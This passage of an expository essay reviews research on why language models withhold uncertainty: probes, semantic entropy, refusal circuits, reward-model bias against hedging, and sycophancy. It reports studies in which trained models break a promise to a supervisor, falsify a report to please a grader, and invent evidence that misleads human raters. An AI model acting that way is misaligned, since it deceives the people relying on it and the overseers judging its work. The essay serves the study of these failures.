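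An experiment described in Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013) is closer to a workplace decision. Teams discussed a choice in which one option looked better than it was, and their leaders then rated each member. Leaders tended to give lower performance ratings to members who challenged that option more, and to find their comments less valuable. The more often members supported it, the higher their ratings.

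*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) tested reputational reporting directly, with 94 participants. Each reporter saw the color of a ball's shell, blue or orange, and reported a color to an evaluator. The evaluator then saw the color of the ball's hidden core and estimated the chance that the shell had been a reliable guide to the core's color. The higher the estimate, the more the reporter earned. Reporters who saw blue had to report blue, but those who saw orange could report either color.

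In one version 60% of the cores were blue, and in the other 80% were. An orange shell made an orange core more likely than not in the first version but not in the second, where blue was still 57% likely. The theory therefore allows for honesty in the first version and rules it out in the second. Experienced reporters planned to be honest 49% of the time in the first and 37% in the second. The difference is in the predicted direction, but lying was still common in the first version, as was honesty in the second. About 30% of reporters were mostly honest in both versions, perhaps because they dislike lying, which the basic theory leaves out.

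The evaluators' average estimates show why blue was the safer report:

| Report and outcome | 60% of cores blue | 80% of cores blue |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, correct | 54.4 | 56.4 |
| Blue, wrong | 35.4 | 30.2 |
| Orange, correct | 58.6 | 58.7 |
| Orange, wrong | 15.2 | 16.8 |

Reporters gained only slightly more from being right about the unlikely color than from being right about the likely one, and they lost far more from being wrong about it. Evaluators had some reason to judge this way, because a wrong orange report proved that the shell had been unreliable, while a wrong blue report might have been a lie. But it meant that reporters risked less by giving the expected answer.

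When Meloso and colleagues replaced the evaluators with computers that took every report at face value, reporters learned to be honest in the 60% version. In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari recommends judging experts by how accurate they turn out to be, not by the advice itself. That should reduce conformity, but reporters had no option to say that they didn't know, so we can't tell from this experiment whether accuracy checks would also stop bluffing.

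Field data are harder to interpret because researchers rarely know what an expert privately believed. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that security analysts' forecasting errors are correlated. Herding would produce that pattern, but so would reading the same news. Backus and Little's evidence that people rarely admit ignorance at work is anecdotal. They quote the economist Steven Levitt, who says he could count on one hand the times he had heard someone in a company tell their boss "I don't know" when asked a question they might have been expected to answer.

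## Whether a language model registers that it does not know

An adviser who bluffs knows that the answer is a guess, but a language model that gives a false answer may have registered no doubt that it could disclose. Researchers can test this more directly in a model than in a person, because they can ask it the same question as often as they like and record every number it computes. They look for signs of doubt in the probabilities of its answers, in how well repeated answers agree, and in its internal activity.

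### The probabilities of answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) did much to start this line of research. Researchers at Anthropic tested language models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated. Accuracy and calibration both got much worse when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely.

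Open-ended questions are harder, because a model splits the probability of one answer among many wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". Kadavath and colleagues therefore had the model write an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true or false and used the probability of "true" as its confidence. Without examples in the prompt, this confidence was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was fairly well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than answers in general.

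### Agreement among repeated answers

Asking again can expose a guess, as with the chatbot's three birthdays for Adam Kalai. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. Semantic entropy is the spread of a model's answers over different meanings. In its simpler version, it takes three steps:

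1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in how it picks its words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Compute −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of the answers in each group.

If all ten answers mean "Paris", the semantic entropy is 0, even if the wording differs. If five answers name one city, three name another and two name a third, it is about 1.03. If all ten name different cities, it is 2.30. LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, one of the models tested, gave a different function for the protein STARD10 each time, and semantic entropy correctly flagged these answers as guesses.

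Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for picking out wrong answers, compared with 0.698 for the true-or-false method and 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. But semantic entropy can group answers incorrectly. When LLaMA answered "1998" on one attempt and "1 October 1998" on others, it treated these as different answers and flagged a correct one.

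Semantic entropy can't catch an error that the model repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further attempts. On these, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. A poor result was almost guaranteed, since the researchers chose these errors for their consistency. More worryingly, in two families of models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more.

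### Internal activity

A model may also have internal signs of doubt that don't show up in its answers. Researchers look for them with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to predict, for example, whether its answer will be right. Probes can also be trained to predict semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question repeatedly. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reports that they could do this from the activations at the end of a question, before the model began its answer. The activations therefore already differ between questions the model will answer consistently and questions on which it will guess.

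Probes often do worse on new kinds of question. Kadavath and colleagues ran an early test of this using a method closely related to probing. They added an extra output to their largest model, then trained it and the rest of the model to predict from a question alone whether the model would answer correctly. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions.

| Type of question | After training on trivia only | After training on the first four types |
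|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over well to arithmetic but poorly to the other three types. The model may have learned partly to recognize hard trivia questions rather than to judge what it knows. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's, so the predictions reflected some self-knowledge.

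Later probes have the same weakness. *Semantic Entropy Probes* finds that probes trained to predict accuracy outperform probes for semantic entropy on the tasks they were trained on, but do worse on unseen tasks. A developer who relies on a probe should therefore test it on the questions people will ask.

### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

A probe can detect a signal that has no effect on what the model writes, so researchers test a signal's effect by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. Ferrando et al. (2024) found internal patterns that depend on whether a model recognizes a person or a film, and used them to make the model refuse questions about people it did recognize.

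In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced a mechanism of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time. They worked with features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to go with a particular concept. The mechanism runs roughly as follows:

1. Any prompt in the form of a conversation with an assistant activates "can't answer" features, so the model's default is to decline.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen this default.
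3. If the name is familiar, features for that person activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones.
4. With the default suppressed, the features that promote a particular answer decide what the model writes.

When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, all four steps occurred and the model answered "basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, the third step failed and the model responded that it couldn't find a record of him. When they then switched on the "known answer" features for the Batkin question, the model named a sport, apparently at random.

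The same mechanism can produce a false answer without intervention. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, even though the model couldn't name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined without intervention when they asked about a less famous researcher.

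The mechanism registers whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows a particular fact about the person. It also only partly explains whether the model answers or refuses. The researchers had to change the features by large amounts to get these effects, and switching on the "unknown name" features didn't make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

### Errors that look like knowledge

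The Karpathy error suggests that models may be least able to register their ignorance about well-known subjects. Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) by giving two small models 12,293 sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model may wrongly answer "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago often appear together in its training text, in which case it is drawing on a real association, as it would for a correct answer.

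For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the answer. If this changed the model's output more than it did for the average correct answer, they counted the error as one of association. They counted the rest as unassociated, which roughly means guesses. The results for LLaMA-3-8B show how different the two are:

| | Guesses | Association errors |
|---|---|---|
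| Number of errors | 7,381 | 1,406 |
| AUROC of the best probe | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| AUROC of the answer's probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Refused after training to refuse that type | 82% | 33% |

The model's probabilities did not distinguish association errors from correct answers, and even the best probe did so poorly. After Cheang and colleagues trained the model to refuse when it would have guessed, it also refused similar shares of the questions on which it had made association errors (28%) and those it had answered correctly (29.5%).

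Still, a probe score of 0.69 is better than chance, so association errors do leave a faint internal trace. Tan and colleagues found something similar for consistent errors. Their probes scored between 0.75 and 0.86 when trained and tested on the same set of questions, and between 0.69 and 0.79 when tested on a different set. The traces of both types of error may be too weak to act on.

### When the model answers despite its doubts

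There is better evidence that models register a problem and answer anyway when a question has no answer they could know. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of answerable questions and questions that either have no definite answer or come with text that leaves out a necessary fact.

The researchers looked at the scores a model gave to possible first words of its reply. They took the highest score for a word that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score for a word that would begin an admission such as "I don't know". A positive margin means the model is leaning towards answering. The margin's sign matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases.

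The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it distinguished the two with an average AUROC of 0.811, so the models had registered a difference. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

A model computes its scores in a series of layers, and the components in each layer add to a running total, so Nguyen and colleagues could calculate how much each component raised or lowered the margin. To find the important ones, they attached an adjustable gate to each component and tuned the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They then applied pressure to open all the gates, and separately to close them, and kept the components whose gates resisted. These made up a median of 5.2% of each model.

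Components that favor answering tend to sit in earlier layers than those that favor abstaining. Even when a model correctly abstained, its margin in favor of answering rose through the first 80% of the layers before falling sharply. When it wrongly answered, the margin rose until about 90% of the way through, then fell too little to become negative.

Strengthening the components that favor abstaining cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 30% to 20%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32% to about 42%. A small classifier that read the components separately chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own margins. A classifier that read the same number of other components was right only about 69% of the time, so the extra information seems to lie in this circuit.

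Most of that gain came from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32% to 13%. The reported figures imply that the model still answered about 25% of the unanswerable questions, down from about 30%, although a stricter cut-off would lower that share further. An average difference between answerable and unanswerable questions also doesn't prove that the model registered a doubt each time it answered an unanswerable one. The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as what a real person's dissertation was called.

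### Hedges that don't follow doubt

A model can register that something is unfamiliar without having learned to connect this to the words people use for doubt. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model from scratch on Classical Chinese texts alone, without the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. They measured its perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to the model, on 92 prompts of each of three types. The average was 31 for real historical events, 75 for invented ones, and 133 for real events with a fictional twist, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying.

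The model's wording didn't reflect this difference. It used expressions of uncertainty in 8.3% of answers to familiar types of question and only 3.5% of answers to unfamiliar ones. Officials in classical texts often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a confident answer, and the model had apparently learned the phrase as a polite convention. This gap is uncertain because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run. But Chen and colleagues also tested seven English and Japanese models, and none of them hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions. For example, GPT-2 XL, the largest English model, completed a sentence about the population of Mars with "6.6 billion people".

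This is weaker evidence of withholding than it may seem. Perplexity here measures how unexpected the researchers' prompt was to the model, and it can be high without the model registering that its own continuation is false. For two of the Japanese models, perplexity was no higher for invented history than for real history. All eight models were also tiny by current standards. The study does show that a model can learn to hedge purely as a matter of style, so a developer can't assume that a hedge reflects anything the model has registered.

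### Whether stated confidence draws on internal confidence

Most people can't see a model's activations, but they can ask it how sure it is. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated and internal confidence in 30 models and finds that, across individual answers, the two are only weakly linked on average. The link was stronger on easier questions and in more capable models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier results in which assistant models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. It also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that a model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence internally in unrelated patterns.

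*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that a model forms a representation of its confidence while answering, before anyone has asked for a rating, and retrieves it later. This is evidence against the idea, which the earlier results might suggest, that models make up their confidence when asked. The representation also contains information that the probabilities of the words do not.

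The findings are compatible if the model loses much of that information when it turns its internal estimate into a number. If a model reports 95% or 100% for almost everything, those numbers can reflect little of the variation in its internal estimates. Training that rewards confident answers may be part of the reason. A high stated confidence is therefore poor evidence that a model has registered no doubt.

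### How much is withholding

No study has measured how much of models' false confidence is withholding, but Cheang and colleagues offer a rough starting point. About 85% of the errors in their two models were guesses, which leave a clear internal trace, and the rest were association errors. LLaMA learned to refuse 82% of the questions on which it would have guessed, so it could usually act on the trace once trained to. On this evidence, most of the false confidence looks like withholding, in the limited sense that the model had registered something it could have reported.

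That share is probably too high for the questions people usually ask, because many of the test questions were about obscure subjects. On the least popular subjects, LLaMA guessed wrong 94% of the time and made association errors 1% of the time. On the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%, so association errors made up 29% of the two combined.

The share of errors that leave little or no trace may also grow as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 100 errors, 15 of which leave little or no trace. A better model makes just as many of these but only a fifth as many of the others, 17 instead of 85. Almost half of its 32 errors then leave little or no trace. These numbers are invented, but Tan and colleagues found the same pattern for consistent errors. People may also check the better model less because it is right more often.

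If a model has registered a doubt but doesn't express it, developers can reward it for admitting the doubt, or read the internal signal and show it to the person relying on the answer. If it has registered nothing, the doubt has to come from somewhere else, such as a search, a document or another model. Another model can help because different models tend to make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues added a probe that read Llama's activations as it processed Qwen's answers, and the AUROC for catching consistent errors on trivia rose from 0.85 to 0.93. Without such outside help, pressing a model to admit ignorance it hasn't registered would probably just make it decline more questions it can answer.

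## How approval feedback penalizes admissions of uncertainty

Language models often represent uncertainty internally without expressing it in their answers, and approval feedback may be one reason. Even if raters dislike hedging only slightly, the reward model trained on their choices can penalize it more than they would, and training can then remove most of the hedges from the language model's answers.

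### What raters prefer

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four datasets in which raters had compared answers for expressions of doubt and certainty, and found that raters liked plain statements best. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones, and raters preferred hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%).

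These differences are small and may partly reflect the quality of the answers. Writers hedge more when they know less, so hedged answers are probably worse on average than plain ones. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, so its choices may be weak evidence of human taste.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how tone affects ratings by telling models to write either authoritatively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". The raters didn't see these instructions. One group scored the answers for quality, a second marked errors and a third scored assertiveness. Quality and assertiveness scores had a correlation of 0.68, and the cautious answers got the lowest quality scores. But the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters penalized refusals more than any other fault, so a dislike of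 hedging can't explain the whole difference in quality scores.

The error marks are better evidence because Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of that comparison. Raters overlooked more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, although the researchers' own checks found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. The researchers checked a sample from their own experiment, so their figures aren't perfectly neutral. Still, raters seem to take a hesitant tone as a sign of error.

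Raters may penalize hedged answers mainly when they can't check the facts. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports a small test in which nine people, given a reference answer, marked answers as right or wrong. Their marks were accurate 87.3% of the time for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones, so hedging made almost no difference. Marking answers as right or wrong differs from choosing a preferred one, but the result fits Prendergast's model, in which a boss who can't check the work has to judge it by something else.

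Raters' preferences also seem loosely held. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. Wu sometimes secretly showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it, and they failed to notice 91% of these swaps. People who hold preferences this loosely could easily choose an answer for its tone, though the experiment did not test hedging.

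Developers sometimes use language models as judges in place of people, which may make the problem worse. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tested five such judges, which had the reference answers. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers when they were stated plainly and 73.7% when they were hedged. Larger judges were generally less affected, and GPT-4 Turbo was slightly more likely to accept the hedged versions. In another test, a judge preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers reduced that to 22.8%. These judges are all old models, so current ones may do better.

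### The reward model's penalty

A reward model turns raters' choices into scores. In the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores determines how often raters should prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

where *r* is the score and exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. If raters choose the plain version of an answer over the hedged one 55% of the time, the gap is about 0.2. If they choose it 73% of the time, the gap is 1.

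Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model whose training data included the four datasets they had searched. The model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. By the formula, a gap that large would mean that raters chose the plain version more than 99% of the time, far more often than they did. The test used only the openings of answers, such as "I think it's", so the exact scores may not mean much. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a related bias in which reward models favored answers that came with a high numerical confidence score, regardless of the answers' quality.

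Newer reward models have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one at the top of a public leaderboard. The researchers took questions with known answers from four test sets covering math, general knowledge and reasoning, and wrote each answer both bluntly ("The answer is X") and with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X").

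A reward model that can tell correct answers from wrong ones should score a blunt correct answer highest, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, then a blunt wrong one. On average, all five models scored the blunt wrong answer above the hedged wrong one. The table shows how often each model scored the hedged wrong answer above the blunt wrong one, averaged over the four test sets. It also shows how much less often each scored the correct answer above a blunt wrong one when the correct answer was hedged. The "after" columns give the results of a correction that Fein and colleagues devised.

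| Reward model | Prefers hedged error, before | Prefers hedged error, after | Accuracy lost to hedging, before | Accuracy lost to hedging, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 34% | 46% | 9.4 points | −3.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 60% | 30.6 points | −1.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 64% | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 70% | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
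| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 60% | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |

The models lost an average of 22.6 percentage points of accuracy before the correction. The older model lost the least, but its accuracy was low to begin with. On all four test sets, it preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged correct one more than half the time. The only exception to the bias against hedged errors was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which preferred the hedged error 62.6% of the time on one set of general-knowledge questions.

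The correction works on the reward model's activations. Fein and colleagues averaged these for hedged answers and for blunt ones, and took the difference. This gives a direction, *p*, which roughly represents hedging. They then removed whatever part of each new answer's activations, *h*, lay along that direction:

*h*′ = *h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*

If *h* and *p* had only two numbers each, an *h* of (3, 4) and a *p* of (1, 0) would give (0, 4). In a real model they have thousands, so removing one direction leaves nearly everything else in place. The five models' average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

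The correction also revealed that some reward models contained a useful signal of when hedging was appropriate. Skywork-Llama-8B originally preferred the blunt version of a correct general-knowledge answer 98.8% of the time when it could identify the correct answer and 87.2% of the time when it couldn't. After the correction, these figures fell to 74.3% and 23.1%, so it mostly favored hedging on the questions it got wrong. The difference was much smaller on math questions (59.9% and 50.8%).

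A similar correction for stated confidence worked less consistently. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and tested whether each reward model preferred higher confidence on questions it could answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but a correction 1.5 times as strong reduced it to almost nothing. For both Llama-based models, the full correction worsened the correlation and only a weaker one helped.

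These results cover only short answers with one stock hedge in front. Fein and colleagues also didn't train a language model with the corrected reward models, so it isn't clear that a language model trained that way would hedge in the right places.

### Agreement in place of doubt

A model can also hide its ignorance by agreeing with the user. If someone writes "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney, is that right?", a model that lacks the answer can confirm the user's guess. If raters like agreement, approval feedback will encourage this kind of sycophancy.

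For each of the same five reward models, Fein and colleagues took questions the model had judged correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which had one of the best records when the user was right, did so 58% of the time.

Removing a direction from the activations made the reward models less likely to favor wrong suggestions, but always with some drawback, such as making them less likely to favor right ones. This is perhaps unsurprising, because a good answer should agree with a user who is right. A reward model can recognize "I'm not entirely sure" from the words alone, but it has to judge whether the suggestion is right before it can tell whether agreement is a fault.

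Agreement can be worse than an ordinary bluff for the person relying on the answer, because it looks like independent confirmation of what they already believed.

### How training amplifies a small bias

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard form of approval feedback. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out what happens when developers train a language model to raise the scores a reward model gives its answers. Developers usually maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The optimization strength, β, sets the weight of the reward relative to that penalty.

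At the optimum, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(β*r*), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Answers with higher scores *r* become more common, and a larger β makes the shift stronger.

Theorem 1 of the paper describes what this does to any bounded measure of behavior, *g*. For a given prompt,

average of *g* after training − average of *g* before = Cov(*g*, exp(β*r*)) / E[exp(β*r*)]

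The covariance and the expected value E are both taken over the original model's answers. The covariance is positive if answers that show the behavior tend to have above-average weights, and negative if they tend to have below-average weights. A behavior therefore becomes more common exactly when it is overrepresented among the original model's high-scoring answers.

Shapira and colleagues apply this to agreement with false beliefs, but it covers hedging too. As an invented example, suppose a model hedges 40% of its answers to some question, and the reward model gives every unhedged answer one more unit of reward than every hedged one. Set *g* to 1 for a hedged answer and 0 for any other, and set the reward to 0 for hedged answers and 1 for the rest. At β = 1, the weights are 1 for hedged answers and 2.718 for unhedged ones:

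average weight = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2.718 ≈ 2.031

covariance = 0.4 × 1 − 0.4 × 2.031 ≈ −0.412

change in hedging = −0.412 / 2.031 ≈ −0.203

Hedging falls from 40% to about 20%. At β = 2 it falls to about 8%. More generally, the new rate is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × exp(β × gap))

where the gap is the extra reward for leaving out the hedge. A one-unit gap corresponds to raters choosing the unhedged version 73% of the time, which is a fairly strong preference. The table adds a gap of 0.2, which corresponds to 55%.

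| Optimization strength (β) | Hedging with a gap of 0.2 | Hedging with a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 35% | 20% |
| 2 | 31% | 8% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.4% |

How much training reduces hedging depends only on the strength of raters' preference against it multiplied by the strength of the training. If the training is strong enough, raters who are nearly indifferent to hedging may still end up with a model that rarely hedges.

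The formula also shows a limit of repairing the reward model. If a correction reduces the gap to zero, hedging stays at 40% however long training continues. This preserves the model's existing hedges but doesn't move them to the answers that need them. Moving them requires a reward that favors hedges on wrong answers and blunt statements on right ones. If the original model never hedges on a question, this kind of reweighting can't introduce hedges, because zero times any weight is still zero.

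Some developers skip the training and have the model write several answers, then show the user the one the reward model scores highest. The effect is similar. If the reward model always ranks unhedged answers higher, the user sees a hedged answer only when every candidate is hedged. With four candidates and a 40% hedging rate, that happens about 2.6% of the time.

Real rewards are less uniform than this, since hedged answers vary in quality. At high optimization strengths, a few hedged answers with exceptionally high scores could reverse the trend, because the exponential gives extreme scores so much weight. Training also only approximates the ideal solution. But in experiments on agreement, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and that models drifted in every setup they tried.

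### What happens to trained models

Zhou and colleagues compared models before and after approval feedback. In the GPT-3 family, the original model and a version trained on example answers both used more expressions of doubt than of certainty. The version trained with approval feedback used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, as did the Llama 2 models after training. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* also found that models stated higher confidence relative to their accuracy after approval feedback. These comparisons fit the theory, although released models can differ in other ways too. Models may also pick up some of their confident style by imitation, since *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that expressions of doubt and certainty vary by subject in the text that models learn from.

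In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied how raters judge models' answers. They trained small models of the time to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, or ten minutes for a program.

Training raised people's approval of the question-answering model's outputs by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward model, and of the programs by 14.3 points, but the outputs were hardly any more accurate. In one of the question-answering setups, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The question-answering model began to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and the programs became harder to read while still passing the simple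 tests that people tended to run.

Wen and colleagues didn't measure hedging, and their question-answering model couldn't abstain because it had to pick an answer and argue for it. They also had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they simulated human checking instead. Even so, the results show that training can remove signs of uncertainty other than hedges. A reader might notice that a bare guess has no support, but invented evidence gives them less reason to check.

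Training for agreement doesn't necessarily make a model's underlying confidence less accurate. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward of 1 for agreeing with a wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for confident language. Sahoo then measured calibration error on 1,000 multiple-choice questions by grouping the answers by confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The error was 0.097 for the original model and 0.103 for the trained one, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.38). The paper therefore found no clear evidence of the collapse its title describes.

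Sahoo suggests that the null result arose because the training was too weak, since the original model had tended to correct the wrong answers. The measurement may matter as much, because Sahoo took confidence from the probabilities of the options A to D, not from anything the model wrote about its own certainty. A model could keep well-calibrated probabilities and still learn to write without expressing any doubt. We would expect the null result whether training changed only the wording or changed very little at all.

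Later training can also change where in an answer a model's doubt is visible. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of one small model on the same math problems. The first imitated a larger model's correct solutions. The second wrote its own solutions and was rewarded for correct final answers. The third also wrote its own, but the larger model guided it word by word. None learned from human approval, so the study bears on later training in general.

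Li and colleagues measured a model's confidence by how strongly it favored its most likely next words, and used this to predict which problems it would solve before it began to reason. The original model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.594, where 0.5 is chance. Training by imitation reduced this to 0.526, while training with word-by-word guidance raised it to 0.644. Training with rewards for correct answers reduced it to 0.320, so the model tended to be more confident about the problems it would get wrong.

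A score that far below chance is still informative, because reversing the signal would give 0.680, a higher score than any other version's. Once the reasoning was complete, the same model's confidence was the most useful of the three. Li and colleagues had each model solve every problem many times and took the most common answer. When they counted only the most confident 10% of attempts, this model's accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8%, while that of the other two fell by about five points. In this case, training made the model's doubts misleading at one stage and more informative at another, rather than simply removing them.

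### A habit, or an attempt to please the grader

If training makes a model hedge less, the model may have formed a habit of answering confidently because such answers scored well, or it may have learned to infer what its grader wants and supply it. Both produce the same behavior until the model has evidence that the grader's preferences have changed.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a test for reward-seeking. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. By this definition, a model that earns high rewards out of habit isn't reward-seeking.

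The researchers used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained two versions of each copy on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, to give them opposite beliefs about what OpenAI's automated grader rewarded and what its leadership wanted. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. The researchers didn't simply state the preferences in an instruction because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize it as a test.

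Each version then worked on a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Point in training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In one example, the late version wrote "Would grader mark that as a pass?", noted that its plan was deceptive, and went ahead. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

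Later versions might simply be better at absorbing the documents. To check for this, the researchers also used disagreements over trivial points of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more, but their answers changed much less when the documents described a disagreement between, say, users and OpenAI's leadership. A general improvement in learning from documents should have affected both. The method was also tested on models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but in three of four tests it failed to show that the model trained to please users put them ahead of the grader.

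The experiment shows that at least one kind of training can produce more than habit, but this may not explain missing hedges. The grader in the documents was an automated program that scores code, not a human rater or a model of one. In the promise task, honesty meant admitting that the job couldn't be finished, which is similar to admitting ignorance but not the same. Højmark and colleagues point out that reward-seeking can depend on context. A model might reason about its grader in a coding task but follow simple habits about what satisfies users in ordinary conversation, where most hedging would take place.

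Researchers could use the same method to test this. They could train one version of a model to believe that graders reward admissions of doubt and another to believe that graders punish them, then ask both versions questions they can't answer. If both bluff equally often, the bluffing is probably a habit.

### Selection and incentives

A model most resembles a subordinate with a boss at the start of training, when raters may reward confidence and agreement in answers they can't check. The late version of o3 also behaved somewhat like an employee who has worked out what the appraisal measures and cares more about that than about the company's stated values.

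Training can suppress hedging without the model having anything like fear or ambition. Shapira and colleagues' formula does not represent what a model expects to happen to it. Hedged answers became rarer because they scored lower, which can happen even if the model never learns that hedging is unwelcome.

The remedy depends on whether a model hides its doubts to seek reward or merely out of habit. Assuring a reward-seeking model that doubts are welcome might work, at least while the model believes it. The late version of o3 broke its promise far less often once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, although it needed further training to form that belief. A model acting out of habit doesn't expect punishment, so the assurance has no such expectation to change, though an instruction to hedge might still affect what the model writes.

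An employee can also adapt to the listener, keeping quiet in front of one boss and confiding in another. A model trained on feedback from many raters may apply their average preference in every conversation, even with people who would much rather be told when it is unsure. However, developers can inspect and change the model's evaluator in a way that no company can with a boss. Fein and colleagues found a reward model's bias against hedging in its activations and removed most of it by subtraction.

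## How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

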